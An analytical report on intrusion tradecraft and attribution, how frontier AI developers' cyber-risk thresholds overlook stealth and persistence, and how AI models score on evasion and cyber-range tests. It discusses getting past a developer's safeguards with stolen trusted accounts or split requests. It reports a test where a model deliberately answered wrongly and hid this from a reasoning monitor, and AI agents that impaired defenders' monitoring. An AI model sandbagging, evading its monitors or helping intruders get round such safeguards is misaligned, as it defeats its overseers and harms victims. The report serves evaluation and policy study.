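Other details didn't fit North Korea's Lazarus group. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* notes that Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while this attacker used "123". North Korea also had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

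Kaspersky's researchers then compared the hidden record with the program itself. Their report, *The devil's in the Rich header*, explains that the record described an old version of the development software, but the program referred to a component that did not exist when that version came out, and its code had features that only a later version produced. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another copy of the program, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun, that still contained the genuine record.

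Other researchers can check the mismatch in the file. This matters because Kaspersky is a Russian company, and a reader might be cautious when it clears North Korea of an attack that Western governments later blamed on Russia. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that the attackers had expected someone to find the record and had counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

Exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky traced a server in Argentina through a reseller in Bulgaria to a customer who had connected through a commercial privacy service. The last lead was a contact address linked to a small network in Kazakhstan. Some of the attacker's habits resembled those of a Russian-speaking group, but Kaspersky thought this could be another frame-up.

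American officials seem to have had better information. Within weeks, two of them anonymously told the *Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible. The public accusation came only in October 2020, when a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). Britain blamed the unit "with high confidence" the same day, SecurityWeek reported. According to Fry and Rebo's *Summary* (2020), the indictment alleges that the hackers imitated North Korean malware and hid the path to their servers. No court has tested the evidence for these charges.

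### Turla and the borrowed backdoors

Turla, a Russian espionage group that the US government attributes to the FSB security service, used another group's actual tools and servers. In an advisory with Britain's NCSC, the NSA (2019) reported that Turla had broken into the infrastructure of an Iranian group. Turla stole files, lists of active victims, login details and recordings of what the Iranian operators typed. It could then use the Iranians' backdoors to enter networks the Iranians had already compromised, and build its own copies of their tools. According to the NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*, the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims.

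Investigators recognised the takeover by comparing who had installed the backdoors with who used them later. In some cases, the backdoor had been installed from an address associated with Iranian groups, and servers associated with Turla then connected to it. Some other victims already had Turla's own malware when the Iranian tools arrived. A log from one victim's network showed Turla scanning more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian backdoors.

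The scanning also suggested that the Iranians weren't cooperating, since partners could have told Turla where to look. The NSA judged that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with" Turla's use of their tools. Identifying who is using a tool doesn't establish who wrote it. Britain had published two advisories on Turla's use of the programs before further victims led analysts to conclude that the programs were very likely Iranian.

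It is less clear that Turla did this mainly to have Iran blamed. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years, and Microsoft thinks the purpose was espionage. Taking over a backdoor gives Turla access with little effort, and the disguise may be a secondary benefit. In one of these cases, Turla broke into a Pakistan-based group's servers and gave some of its own malware names similar to that group's, which Microsoft thinks may have been an attempt at impersonation. Again, investigators saw traffic from the captured servers to servers they already associated with Turla.

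The method has drawbacks. The other group chose the victims, who may not be the ones Turla wants. And if that group is careless, defenders investigating it may find Turla as well.

In both cases, the disguise covered only part of the operation. Olympic Destroyer had to run, so its code could not match the forged record, and Turla had to collect what it stole, so traffic eventually reached its own servers. Investigators saw through both disguises, but if a false flag works completely, researchers attribute the attack to the group the attacker framed. The known cases therefore can't show how often false flags succeed, just as published dwell times can't include intruders nobody has found.

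### What identification costs an attacker

Most responses to an attack require a known culprit. A government must name a person or organisation to impose sanctions, and a prosecutor needs a defendant. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. Lin argues that the prospect of attribution also makes deterrence possible, because attackers can never be sure of staying hidden.

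Governments don't always need public proof to attribute an intrusion. On October 7, 2016, American officials formally blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that their statement provided no supporting evidence. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and that few give a level of confidence. Agencies have a reason to withhold evidence, because publishing an intercepted message may show the target how they obtained it.

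Even if no private investigator can identify an intruder, a government with other sources may still accuse the intruder. But keeping those sources secret makes the accusation easier to deny. Cisco Talos notes that an accused state can cite a security company's honest mistake in its defence, so a false flag may be useful even if it never convinces an intelligence agency. Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more, partly because outside experts can then test and improve the attribution.

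A more serious objection is that many identified attackers go unpunished. All six GRU officers lived in Russia when the United States charged them. One, Anatoliy Kovalev, already faced American charges over the 2016 election. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) cites research by the security company ESET showing that the same hacking group was still destroying data in Ukraine in 2025, five years after the indictment. When Britain said in 2020 that it hoped exposure would deter further attacks, ITV News' *UK exposes Russian military intelligence cyber attacks against Tokyo Olympics* (2020) called that hope optimistic.

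An attacker's expected penalty is roughly the chance of identification, times the chance that punishment follows, times the severity of the punishment. If a state's hackers almost never face punishment, raising their chance of identification from 50% to 90% adds little to their expected penalty. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that states might lose their fear of getting caught if nothing happened to those that were. Anonymity matters more to criminals within reach of the police, such as Monsegur and the operator of Silk Road, who were both arrested, because they can go to prison if they are identified.

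States can still lose something from exposure. When Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. The operators of a Spanish-language campaign began dismantling it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. The intruders behind two other campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, also retreated after Kaspersky reported on them, even though the reports did not name a suspected country.

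## What do current definitions of AI cyber hazard say about this tradecraft?

The intelligence service reading the fisheries ministry's papers could ask an AI model for help with almost any part of the work, including staying unnoticed in the network, replacing lost relays, and checking its own habits for anything that might identify it. Whether the model's developer treats that help as dangerous depends partly on how it defines a dangerous level of cyber ability.

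Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published definitions of AI cyber hazard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six belong, lists them side by side in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), as they stood in January 2026. The report includes only thresholds on which there is consensus, so a company may address hidden access elsewhere in its framework.

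### The six companies' wording

Amazon's threshold is the narrowest, and its wording doesn't cover anything after the break-in. A model reaches the threshold by materially helping a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

Google DeepMind's definition is the broadest. It covers any model that gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Whether this includes help with any of the four tradecraft skills depends on how the company's staff estimate the harm.

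Meta describes outcomes instead of abilities. These outcomes include the automated "end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network, the automated exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them, and widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

Microsoft defines four levels. At "High", a model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by developing complex malware "or other tactics, techniques, and procedures". That phrase could include ways of staying hidden, since analysts use it for everything an intruder habitually does. At "Critical", a model either helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened (strongly protected) targets.

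Of the thresholds the Forum prints, only Anthropic's refers directly to stealth. It covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and one of its examples is orchestrating "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". "Extensive" suggests the number of machines affected more than the length of the intrusion. The example is also listed under destructive attacks, so it may not cover spying that only involves reading documents. Still, anyone applying this wording has a clear reason to test whether a model can avoid detection.

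OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is "Critical" if it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

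OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still applied the two "Critical" conditions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI and Meta both use the phrase "end-to-end". Under the kill chain model, a complete attack includes installing a backdoor and opening a C2 channel, so the phrase covers some tradecraft. But it doesn't specify how long the attacker must keep access. An intruder who breaks in at noon, copies a mail server and leaves by five has carried out an end-to-end attack, even if the victim notices at six. A model could pass a test of that attack without being able to keep access for a week.

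### The wording for California and the European Union

Legislators have given these company documents a legal role. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the "catastrophic" risks in the California law and the "systemic" risks in the EU code.

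In this document, OpenAI defines the cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making them easier for malicious actors or by increasing their impact. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. Only "operational use" could plausibly include what attackers do in the months after a break-in.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. These thresholds illustrate severe harm, so other harms could also qualify, but espionage fits the thresholds badly. The fisheries ministry would lose its negotiating position without anybody dying, and the loss would build up over eighteen months. Volt Typhoon's years inside American utilities would not reach either threshold unless the group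 used its access to disrupt something.

OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers, which do mention tradecraft. Tier 1 is for models that offer no more than public resources, or that give material technical help using known methods. One example is operational security guidance "extending campaign longevity". Tier 2 is for models that give small organisations substantial help. Its examples include conducting "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns and operating consistently enough to avoid discovery. Tier 3 includes adaptation to hardened defences and sustained operations without human intervention.

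These phrases all come from the column of examples. The descriptions that define Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the "High" and "Critical" wording of the *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't mention stealth or duration. Because the Tier 2 example uses the word "or", a model that could run only short, noisy campaigns would also fit it. OpenAI puts advice on operational security in the lowest tier, alongside requests for exploit information that is already public.

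OpenAI addresses stealth more directly in its tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. Those tiers cover a model's ability to evade detection reliably, work alone for extended periods, and acquire resources despite active countermeasures. A patient intruder needs much the same abilities, but the tiers concern a model hiding from the people responsible for it. At the ministry, the model would be helping a human hide from a victim.

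| Text | Duration of access | Covert infrastructure | Stealth | Attribution | Broader phrase that might cover the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | No | No | None |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No | "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | No | "high impact cyber attacks" |
| Meta | No | No | No | No | "end-to-end compromise" |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | No | "other tactics, techniques, and procedures" |
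| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | No | No | No | "end-to-end cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, document for California and the EU: definitions | No | No | No | No | "operational use"; "end-to-end cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, document for California and the EU: examples | Yes | No | Yes | In part, as operational security | "sustained end-to-end operations" |

The first six rows cover the thresholds the Forum printed. The last two cover OpenAI's cyber tiers but not its loss-of-control tiers. None of the wording mentions the servers and relays that carry an intruder's traffic, and none mentions misleading investigators about who is responsible.

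### The thresholds at the ministry

Suppose a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities but very good at advising an operator on how to stay unnoticed. The service already has a stolen password, so it doesn't need help getting in. With the model's advice, it keeps its access for the full eighteen months instead of three.

This model would not reach Amazon's threshold because it finds no vulnerabilities, and it would not reach Meta's because a human operator carries out the operation. It might reach Microsoft's "Critical" level, since a spy agency is a well-resourced expert, but only if the ministry counts as a hardened target and the strategy counts as new. Anthropic's reference to hard-to-detect intrusions fits the model's ability well, although the operation against the ministry is not destructive. Whether the model reached Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on how much harm the company's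 staff thought the stolen papers could do.

OpenAI's "High" level is the hardest to apply. Staying hidden is a bottleneck for spies, but the definition refers to bottlenecks to *scaling* operations. The model would qualify more easily if it let the service spy on thirty ministries with the staff it once needed for one than if it made a single intrusion last six times as long. Under the tiers for California and the EU, the model's advice would match the Tier 1 example of operational security guidance. Tier 2 mentions long stealthy campaigns, but it is written for small organisations, not intelligence services.

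Reasonable people could disagree about several of these readings, partly because the thresholds contain words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges leave developers to use their own judgement. There would be far less room for disagreement about a model that could find new zero-days in well-protected software.

### Novices and autonomous attacks

The Forum's main finding is that the companies' thresholds have converged on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out complete attacks with no human involved. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. The Forum describes this as an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community, but its report is based on discussions among its own members' experts, so the report is better evidence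 of what AI developers think than of what the wider community thinks.

Highly skilled groups get much less attention. According to the Forum, frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for how APTs might use AI, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's reference to well-resourced experts is an exception. The Forum suggests that APTs may gain less from AI in the near term because they are already skilled, and that they may pay more attention to international norms.

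This focus helps explain why tradecraft is mostly missing. A novice who wants a ransom has little use for staying hidden in a network for eighteen months. Long, hidden access is mainly useful to spies and saboteurs, whom the thresholds mostly leave out. The two concerns could overlap if a model gave a small criminal group the patience and discipline that now take a state's resources. A novice threshold could cover that case if the people applying it tested for it.

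The Forum recommends five indicators for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are whether it can, significantly better than other available resources,

- help plan an attack,
- discover a new zero-day exploit, or help to,
- develop complex malware, or help to,
- gain further privileges or move through a network, or help to,
- attack a hardened target on its own.

A tester could build a test for each of these without checking whether an intruder would still have access a month later. The Forum does note, in its list of existing methods, that cyber ranges can evaluate an agent's ability to "remain hidden" in realistic networks. It also recommends that developers plan their tests from the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, both of which include persistence and C2. But it leaves these skills out when it lists the evidence for a threshold decision.

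Ease of measurement may be one reason definitions leave out tradecraft. The Forum says companies favour capability thresholds because these are easier to measure than the risk itself. A working exploit is among the easiest things to measure in this field. But the Forum doesn't give this as the reason for leaving out tradecraft.

### How OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI has applied its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", to one model so far. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. It had previously rated models no higher than "High". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

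On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. The company explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working exploits without human direction. This closely follows the exploit condition. OpenAI's explanation doesn't claim that Astra can devise and carry out a complete attack, which is the only part of the "Critical" definition that might have covered tradecraft. That claim wasn't needed, because a model has to meet only one of the two conditions.

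The published evidence has the same emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists six automated tests, which cover finding flaws, turning them into exploits, breaking through the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, and working out how a program functions without its source code. In ExploitBench, a model gets full marks for a vulnerability once it can run code of its choice on the target, which is when an intruder would start working to keep access.

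OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections in a version that turned out to lack some of its normal defences. It adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found several unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. As OpenAI describes them, neither exercise involved keeping the access afterwards or hiding it.

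The outside evidence comes closer to tradecraft. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes long scenarios in which the model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. It also has a separate category for evasion, in which Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%). OpenAI had rated Sol "High", so evasion can't explain why the two models were rated differently.

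Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is in slight tension with a threshold that requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The two findings can both be right, because OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. Any disagreement between them is about how well Astra breaks into systems.

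OpenAI considered longer intrusions when it designed its safeguards. It assesses the risk of misuse at the level of whole campaigns, for both well-resourced and smaller attackers, and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to "sustain an intrusion". Its catastrophic scenarios are a self-spreading exploit, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. An attacker might well need months of hidden access for either of the last two. But the evidence OpenAI gives for the rating includes no measurement of whether Astra could help an attacker keep that access.

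In another test, OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI presents this as evidence about how well it can supervise Astra, and leaves it out of the case for the cyber rating. Concealing reasoning is also a different task from concealing network traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Astra would be at the ministry.

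Astra's strength at exploits may have made the missing evidence less important in practice. After OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out "Critical", it strengthened safeguards that apply to many kinds of harmful cyber request, not only requests for exploits. The missing evidence would matter more for a model better at hiding than at breaking in.

### What users may ask for

Thresholds govern the safeguards around a model, and usage rules govern what a particular person may ask it to do. A model can therefore refuse to help with a skill that plays no part in a threshold decision.

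As an example of how a second AI model might screen requests, the Frontier Model Forum suggests looking for ones that combine terms such as "undetectable", "backdoor" and "critical infrastructure". The first two terms describe stealth and persistence, which the Forum's five indicators don't include. The Forum adds that intent is very hard to judge from the words alone, and that a useful screen often has to consider who is asking, what the target is, and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack.

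OpenAI's usage policies prohibit malicious cyber activity in general, according to the Astra system card, and the company may also act against work with legitimate uses if an account shows signs of malicious intent. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether a response is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI's examples of help it restricts for ordinary users are large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and developing chained exploits. Its examples of behaviour that might lead to action against an account are similar. Neither set includes command and control (C2) or avoiding detection, although the general ban on malicious activity would apply to them.

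For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. Security professionals can apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which gives verified users more help with authorised work. These users must add extra security to their accounts, and OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

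The effect of trusted access on what Astra will do is large:

| Type of request | Tasks completed with standard access | Tasks completed with trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised simulated attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Requests about C2 or evading detection would most plausibly count as red-teaming, because people hired to imitate an APT have to imitate how it hides. But OpenAI gives a single figure for red-teaming, so it is unclear whether Astra helps with those requests or they are among the 23% it doesn't complete. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with trusted access. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the programme remains limited to defensive work.

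These figures date from September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the November 5 launch of another product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, and users of that product may get different treatment.

An intelligence service would probably not apply for trusted access under its own name, but it might steal the account of somebody who has it, as it stole the ministry employee's password. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model. The service could also avoid asking for anything that looks like an attack. OpenAI recognises that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions and accounts, into something harmful. Much of the work of maintaining an intrusion consists of such steps, because many people rent servers or check when an office is busy as part of their ordinary work.

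## How well do AI models perform this tradecraft in tests?

Tests leave little doubt that the best AI models can break into networks. There is much less evidence about whether they can stay there unnoticed, and some of it suggests they are still rather bad at it.

### Hiding from security software

Google DeepMind made an early attempt to score operational security separately. Rodriguez and colleagues first looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most resources. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources a colleague of average skill would need to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including SolarWinds, without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks, C2 in three and installation in two.

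By those estimates, keeping access seems to cost little in most attacks. But the experts were estimating the cost of each stage of the kill chain, which has no stage for operational security or attribution avoidance. For example, it has no obvious place for the weeks an intruder spends doing nothing.

The team then took 50 tasks from the private collection of Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. They gave the tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now long out of date, and allowed it 30 commands per task. It solved 11: both of the trivial tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate varied a lot by skill:

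| Skill | Success rate | Probable number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues give only the percentages, so the numbers in the last column are a reconstruction. If each task counted towards a single skill, these are the only whole numbers that produce all four percentages and add up to 11 solved tasks out of 50. If some tasks counted towards two skills, the numbers would be different.

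The model succeeded on six of only fifteen tasks, so its underlying success rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about 20% and 64%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have scored higher on the operational security tasks because they depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, which it often got wrong.

The operational security tasks were unusual in covering how to avoid attribution as well as discovery, but they were also flag tasks. In the evasion tasks, the model had to carry out an operation without being caught by security software, and it succeeded as soon as the flag appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that such a model would be moderately effective at helping attackers keep access undetected. That seems generous, because no task lasted longer than 30 commands and no analyst could review an odd login three months later.

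A year later, evasion had gone from a model's best skill to its worst. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of challenges and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (long scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
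| FrontierCyber (real systems) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It never failed at the other two kinds of task, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. Irregular doesn't say how many evasion tasks there were, but there must have been at least five, because with only four, two unsolved tasks would have limited the average success rate to 50%.

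With so few tasks, a modest improvement in evasion could easily go unnoticed. The 2025 and 2026 scores also come from different tasks, so the rise from 40% to 52% doesn't measure progress. Still, Astra improved on Sol in every other row of the table and more than doubled Sol's score in two of them. This difference is weak evidence that a model's score at breaking in is a poor guide to how well it hides.

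Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests both skills together. Its scenarios use new networks in which a model has to make choices similar to those attackers faced in real incidents. Monitoring tools respond to the model's actions, and simulated employees, some more alert than others, decide whether to believe its claims. To do well, a model has to account for the risk of detection when choosing where to go next. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

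This suggests that models may be useful for operating under surveillance, but the published score combines several skills. Astra could have doubled Sol's success rate by planning better and recovering from more of its own mistakes, while setting off just as many alarms. Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks can't fully reproduce the defences and people in real ones, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long task are still coarse. The benchmark also focuses on how much a model helps unskilled attackers, not intelligence services.

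### Surviving a restart

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* comes closer to testing persistence. It gives a model an objective and a real system, such as a phone, a router or a database, but doesn't tell the model where to look for a weakness. In one type of phone challenge, the model can begin only by sending the phone a text message, and must gain access that survives a restart.

Irregular reports Astra's results by difficulty, not by objective, so it is unclear how many of the 86 challenges Astra solved involved persistence. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in the hardest group, Elite.

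Even a perfect score at surviving restarts would be fairly weak evidence that access could survive for months. A restart is a single, expected event. At the ministry, the operator's access also has to survive eighteen months of other routine disruptions. Suppose one occurs each week and the access has a 95% chance of surviving it. The chance of surviving all 77 weeks of the talks is then 0.95⁷⁷, or about 2%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the access would have to survive each disruption more than 99% of the time.

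That calculation assumes that nobody is looking for the intruder, and so do FrontierCyber challenges. The model succeeds when it recovers a hidden value that appears only once it has met the objective, so a backdoor that any scanner would find counts the same as one that nobody would notice. Irregular says it could add "detection pressure", which would require a model to avoid triggering alerts.

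A test that checks only whether access survives a restart may reward the wrong behaviour. Such access usually depends on something the intruder has left on the machine, which defenders can find. The SolarWinds intruders removed their backdoors from some victims' systems once they could log in like employees. A model that did the same might keep its access to the ministry for longer, but it would do worse on a test that looked for its backdoor after a restart.

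### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI turned to cyber ranges partly because capture-the-flag tasks represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ghanem (2025) listed this fault in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, along with limited complexity and lack of realism. AISI wanted ranges with realistic networks and defensive tools, but it later acknowledged that one range, The Last Ones, had neither active defenders nor defensive tooling.

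AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

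*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's industrial control range, in three of ten. The same article reports three successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while gentic.news reports two. With ten attempts per model, a difference of one success hardly matters.

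AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. They included GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

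| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Allowing for luck, twelve successes in twelve runs suggest an underlying success rate of at least about 78%. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer.

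AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for testing capability. The results therefore describe what the models can do rather than what OpenAI lets ordinary users do with them.

Zero Energy is an impressive test of breaking in, but as a test of tradecraft it has much the same gap as The Last Ones. AISI's announcement mentions stronger controls, but not a SOC watching the network or anyone responding to the intrusion. AISI also reports each run only as solved or unsolved, so leaving traces doesn't count against a model.

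A very fast attacker may have little need to hide. Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days implies a daily detection rate of about 5%. At that rate, defenders would find only about 3% of intruders within 15.4 hours. The real figure would probably be higher, because taking over a network is much easier to detect than staying inactive in one. But a ransomware group may accept that risk, and Zero Energy measures most of what matters to such a group. At the ministry, breaking in faster gives the operator access a few days earlier, but the operator still has to keep it for eighteen months.

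### Six hours against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) did include defenders. All the attackers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. In each run, the researchers told an agent to imitate one of five real groups and gave it a description based on MITRE's page about that group.

Three of the groups are Russian: APT28, APT29 and APT44. The US government blames APT29 for SolarWinds and APT44, a GRU unit, for Olympic Destroyer. The other two are APT41, a Chinese group, and Lazarus, the North Korean group that Olympic Destroyer's makers tried to frame.

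Each imitation attacked two ranges, a company network of about 20 machines and a military scenario with about 15 machines divided between two organisations. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations once. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started, and each run lasted about six hours in total.

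The researchers counted all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacking agent, which took over between 2 and 12 machines per run. In the military scenario, they counted nine runs as successful defences and one as a draw. This pattern held regardless of which group the agent imitated or which model defended, although on the company network the agent took over an average of 9.8 machines against alias2-mini and 4.6 against Opus.

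The split is slightly less clear than it looks, because two runs, one on each range, ended with the attacker in control of exactly two machines but were scored differently. Balassone and colleagues count the run on the company network as a win for the attacker, although their own definition requires control of either three machines or the whole domain. They count the run in the military scenario as a marginal defence, because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

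Differences between the networks explain most of the result. The company network was easy to move around in once an attacker had a foothold, while the military one had strong internal barriers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an earlier study on the same ranges by many of the same researchers, first tested an AI attacker without opposition. The attacker took over the company network in about 4 hours and the military one in about 48 hours, over several sessions. Adding AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%.

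This makes it hard to accept the later study's claim that longer runs would not have changed the outcomes. Balassone and colleagues argue that the attackers in the military scenario had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves, but an attacker had eventually taken over that network when it had eight times as long and no opponent. It is unclear whether an active defender would have kept the attacker out for 48 hours.

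The defenders usually noticed the attackers quickly. In the 13 runs with a recorded detection time, detection took between 8 minutes and just over two hours, with a median of about 30 minutes. *Synthetic APTs* says in its text that three attackers were never detected, but its table lists four. Three of those four were on the company network, so the text may have left out the one in the military scenario. The remaining three runs have no usable detection time, for example because the defender's session ended first.

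An agent could go undetected without being skilled. In the military scenario, the undetected agent guessed passwords more than 80,000 times. Any competent security operations center would have detected this, but the defender, alias2-mini, did not. Alias2-mini was also the defender in two of the other three undetected cases. In the fourth, Opus was the defender and did not detect an agent imitating Lazarus as it took over the whole company network in 84 minutes.

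Early detection did not always help the defenders either. alias2-mini noticed an attacking agent after 8 minutes, but the agent still took 12 machines, including the defender's own. Changing the default passwords on security tools before the attack made more difference than spotting the attacker. Some defenders also made mistakes. In one run, Opus caused five incidents through overzealous security measures, and in another, alias2-mini locked itself out.

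None of the agents used traditional evasion techniques, such as disguising their traffic, encrypting their C2 channel or cleaning up the evidence they left, although several of the groups they were imitating are known for such techniques. In at least two runs the agents interfered with the defenders' monitoring tools, which MITRE classifies as Defense Impairment rather than Stealth.

The one partial exception came in eight of the ten runs on the company network, when the agents took control of the defenders' management software and sent commands through it. To anyone monitoring the network, those commands looked like normal administration. The researchers call this an emergent form of stealth. It resembles Volt Typhoon's use of tools already on the victim's machines, but the agents may simply have chosen the most convenient way to control many machines at once. By then, they had often already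 given themselves away.

The agents may be capable of better tradecraft than they showed in the study. The researchers plan to try specialised evasion tools and instructions that emphasise stealth, either of which might make the agents harder to detect. Opus 4.6 is also weaker than the models that later beat AISI's ranges. Even with descriptions of groups that take great care to hide, though, the agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords.

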